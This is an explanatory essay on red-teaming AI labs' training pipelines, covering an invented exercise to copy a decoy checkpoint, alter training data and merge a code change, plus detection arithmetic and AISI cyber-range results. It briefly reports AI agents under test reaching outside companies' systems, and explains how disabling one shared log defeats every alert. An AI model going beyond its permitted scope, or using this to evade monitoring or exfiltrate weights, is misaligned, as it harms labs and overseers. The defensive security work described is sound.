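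One model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other people's work. The model fees for finding it were less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the misconfiguration.

Microsoft's AI red team attacked an internal service on its Azure cloud, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the steps. The team logged in with a valid account, found the model file and its training data, and copied both out by ordinary means. It used the copies to design inputs that would fool the model, then tried them on the live service. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* describes what may be the same exercise, but in that account the team built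 a rough copy of the model from training data that anyone could read.

MITRE labels each case in ATLAS as an exercise or an incident. The "exercise" label also covers outside research, such as the study of expired domains in image datasets, so it doesn't mean that a company tested its own defenders.

### Choosing an attacker to imitate

The choice of which attacker to imitate determines how much skill, time and money the testers should have. RAND's five classes of attacker are a reasonable starting point. ATLAS supplies the methods, grouped under 16 tactics, which are aims such as getting in, stealing credentials or copying data out. Several of the descriptions fit a training pipeline closely. For example, attackers may move into experiment trackers, notebooks and model registries, and collect material from code repositories.

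ATLAS also rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalogue by this rating and that MITRE updates it monthly. A lab imitating an ordinary criminal group should mostly use realized techniques. One worried about a state has more reason to include techniques that only researchers have demonstrated. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) maps the techniques to the phases of a machine-learning pipeline, which makes it easier to find the ones that apply to, say, data collection.

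Under TIBER-EU, an outside intelligence firm typically spends four to six weeks studying who might attack the organisation and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords. The organisation then chooses at least three attack scenarios, which together must cover stolen information, altered data and interrupted service. One scenario may use methods that nobody has seen yet.

### An invented exercise with three decoys

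Suppose a lab trains models with a trillion weights and wants to test its pipeline. The lab, its exercise and the results are all invented.

The lab sets three goals:

- Copy a dummy checkpoint out of the network. The file contains one terabyte of random numbers. A one-megabyte file could leave unnoticed under almost any traffic limit, so the decoy has to be as large as a real checkpoint.
- Change a marked record in a training dataset. The lab adds a record with a unique number and sets the training program to discard that record after checking the dataset. The goal counts as reached if a training job accepts the altered dataset.
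- Get a harmless change into the training code. The change adds one line that writes a fixed word to a log. It counts once someone has merged it into the main version.

The decoys need the same storage, permissions and monitoring as the real files, or the exercise will only test how well the lab protects decoys. Their names shouldn't give them away, because defenders might ignore an alert about a file called "dummy". The testers send the checkpoint to a server that the lab controls, so no outsider receives it.

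None of the goals involves interrupting a service, although TIBER-EU would require one that does. The lab left it out because stopping a real training run would be expensive, but it could test an interruption separately on a small cluster.

### Rules and stop conditions

A small control team runs the exercise without the lab's defenders knowing about it. The control team signs a contract with the testers stating which systems they may attack and what they may not do. The ECB's examples of forbidden actions include destroying equipment, attacking systems outside the agreed scope, and threatening, bribing or blackmailing employees. Suppliers also have to agree if the testers will touch their machines. Discourse had not agreed when Hacktron broke into OpenAI's forum. The ECB recommends writing the supplier's permission into service contracts in advance.

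The control team can halt the exercise at any time. In the invented exercise, the testers must also stop if they reach a real checkpoint or customer data, if one of their changes is about to enter a real training run, or if they find signs of a real intruder.

Keeping the exercise secret from defenders is risky because they might reasonably stop a training run or call the police if they believe someone has altered the training code. The control team therefore needs a member senior enough to hear about such decisions before anyone carries them out. That person can prevent an expensive, unnecessary response without telling everyone else about the exercise.

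### Where the testers start

| Start | What the testers receive | What this tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | A list of addresses they may attack | Exposed servers, public repositories and the staff's response to deceptive messages | Often the pipeline itself, if they run out of time |
| Developer's laptop | Control of one laptop and its open logins | How far malware from a bad package could spread | How the malware got there |
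| Researcher | An ordinary account and normal work tools | Limits on insiders, and barriers between projects | Everything that keeps strangers out |

NIST says testers usually do the outside test first. The invented lab follows that order and gives each of the three starting points four weeks, for a total of 12 weeks, the minimum TIBER-EU requires for active testing. If the testers haven't got in from outside by the end of the fourth week, the control team gives them the laptop. TIBER-EU calls this kind of help a leg-up. The control team has to log every leg-up, and it should not hand over the goal or switch off a security control.

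A lab that can test only one starting point should probably choose an employee's laptop. The TanStack attackers reached OpenAI's repositories through malware on employees' laptops, and starting there leaves time to test the pipeline. The lab would still need a separate check of what outsiders can reach, since the PyTorch researchers started with only a GitHub account.

### What to record

For each step, the testers record when they took it and whether it worked. The defenders' records show when an automatic alert first went off, when a person first recognised an attack, and when someone cut off the access. These three times are worth keeping separate because an alert doesn't stop an attack if nobody reads it.

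These are the invented results:

| Start | Dummy checkpoint | Marked record | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Developer's laptop | 525 of 1,000 gigabytes copied; alert after 40 minutes, access cut after 70 | Not changed, because the account could only read the dataset | Change proposed; the reviewer reported it after 25 minutes |
| Researcher | Found, but the account could not copy it | Changed without anyone noticing; the training job rejected the dataset's hash | Merged; nobody noticed |

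The lab could present the checkpoint result as a partial success because its defenders saved almost half the file. But the copy left at one gigabit a second, and by RAND's rule of thumb a tenth of the file is enough for a thief:

800,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1 Gbit/s = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

By that standard, the defenders had lost after 13 minutes, long before the first alert. Detection time is therefore of little use unless the lab compares it with the time the attacker needed. With a limit of one megabit a second, the same 70-minute response would have kept the loss to about half a gigabyte.

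Only the hash check protected the dataset, and nobody noticed the attempt to change it. A researcher who could also change the expected hash would have succeeded. The merged code change is the most serious result. Requiring a named owner to approve changes to that part of the code would help more than blaming the colleague who approved this one.

The lab should avoid combining these results into a single score. Seven of the nine attempts fell short of their goals, or eight if half a checkpoint counts as a failure, and either number makes the lab look safer than it is. TIBER-EU tests have no pass or fail result, and the ECB describes them as snapshots.

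### Four chances to notice, or only one

To copy the checkpoint from the laptop, the testers had to take four steps. They used the developer's login, searched for a storage token, opened the checkpoint's folder and sent the file out. Suppose the defenders notice each step half the time. If the four chances are independent, the probability that they notice at least one step is:

1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 ≈ 94%

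Now suppose that all four alerts depend on one log, which records the intruder's activity only half the time. The defenders then notice either all four steps or none, so the probability that they notice the intruder falls to 50%. An intruder who can switch off the log won't trigger any of the alerts.

Even the 94% slightly overstates how well the defenders do, because it includes cases where they notice only the final step, when the file is already leaving. The chance that they notice an earlier step is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%.

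Most labs will be somewhere between these extremes. To estimate where, they can remove one source of logs at a time from the exercise's records and count how many steps they would still have noticed. The choice of source can matter a lot. In AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the AI agents' activity, while a more advanced system, which scanned the cloud and had sensors on individual machines, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't report how long either alert took.

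### What five failed attacks prove

Suppose the lab runs five similar exercises and the testers fail every time. It would be tempting to conclude that the pipeline is safe, but five attempts are very few. To find the highest success rate that fits this result at 95% confidence, we look for the rate *p* at which five failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

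The true success rate could therefore be as high as 45%. Lowering that limit to below 10% would take 29 failed attempts in a row, and below 5% would take 59. At 12 weeks each, 29 exercises would last nearly seven years, during which the pipeline would change many times. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally good, so five attempts by the same team with the same favourite methods provide weaker evidence.

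A single successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that at least one route exists. Exercises are better at finding weaknesses than at showing that there are none, so a lab should choose testers and starting points that make success likely.

### Replaying, repairing and retesting

When active testing ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. Under TIBER-EU, the testers deliver their report within four weeks, and the defenders then match their own logs to each step of the attack. Both groups go through the attack together in a replay, which must happen within ten weeks of the end of testing. They discuss what the testers could have done with more time, and can then try other attacks and responses together, which is called purple teaming.

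The ECB suggests ideally waiting until after these sessions to clean up, including changing any compromised passwords. That seems risky for a lab, since a real intruder could find the same passwords in the meantime. The lab can change them immediately and use the logs for the replay.

The repair plan under TIBER-EU lists the cause of each weakness, who will fix it, by when, and the risk of leaving it unfixed. The process ends with a certificate that the organisation ran the test properly, but this doesn't show that the repairs work, so the lab has to arrange its own retest. Testers should repeat the original attack and then try variations, as Elad Meged did with Anthropic's repaired workflow. A retest would also catch a repair that somebody approved but never made.

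Taking TIBER-EU's time limits together with its expected durations, a full test could last about 65 weeks:

26 (preparation) + 9 (intelligence and planning) + 12 (testing) + 18 (closure) = 65 weeks

Because full red-team exercises are expensive, the ECB expects organisations to run one only about every three years. NIST suggests that yearly penetration tests may be enough if the organisation runs cheaper checks in between. A lab's pipeline can change a lot in three years, so a short exercise with one goal every few months would probably be more useful than a full one every three years. The lab could still run a full exercise before training a model much more dangerous than its predecessors.

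### AI systems as testers

AI agents could make frequent testing affordable. AISI measures their ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

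Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in three of ten runs and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing in two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten runs. That version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten runs.

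The improvement from three successful runs to six could be luck. If both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap of at least three runs. More importantly, the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access already gained. The results show that these models can link many steps together, but not whether they could do so unnoticed, which is much of what a red-team exercise tests.

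AISI's exercise on its own platform is closer to real use. Its staff compared three ways of working with the models. Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest to set up and produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical", but many were exaggerated or wrong. Experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time. Letting an agent attack the system gave more reliable results, both when it worked alone and when a person approved each action, and both methods found the misconfiguration behind the five-step chain.

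Agents that cost little to run also make it easier to repeat an attack 29 times, but 29 failures by one model would mainly show that this model can't get in. Another model, or a person, might find a way in that it misses every time.

In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems belonging to outside companies, so test environments need containment. Telling the agent to stay inside is not enough, so the environment should have no connection to the internet, and its credentials should not work anywhere else. Someone outside it should also be able to shut everything down. For now, it makes sense to let agents attack a staging copy, as AISI did, and have people test the live pipeline. The copy has to match the live pipeline closely, or the agent may miss flaws that the copy lacks.

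### Can an exercise imitate a powerful state?

The most serious objection to these exercises is that they leave out the methods of the strongest attackers. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and aren't bound by the legal and ethical limits on testers. A state might bribe an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery or use a flaw nobody else knows about. Hired testers can't bribe employees, and will rarely have the means to do the other two.

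If the testers fail to copy the checkpoint, a state might still succeed, so a good result is weak evidence of security. A bad result is more reliable, because a state could also do anything the testers achieve in 12 weeks under strict rules. In the hypothetical exercise, a researcher's account was enough to get a change into the training code, which the lab would need to fix regardless of who its strongest opponent is.

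Leg-ups can also bring an exercise closer to what a state could do. The control team can't let testers bribe a researcher, but it can give them what the bribe would have bought. It can also give them control of one server, as if they had broken in through an unknown flaw. The exercise then tests whether the lab's other protections hold and whether anyone notices the intrusion.

An exercise that skips a step doesn't show how hard that step would have been, and a state may also be better than the testers at hiding during the later steps. A lab that reports that testers failed to steal its weights should therefore say which attacker the testers imitated, where they started and what help they received.
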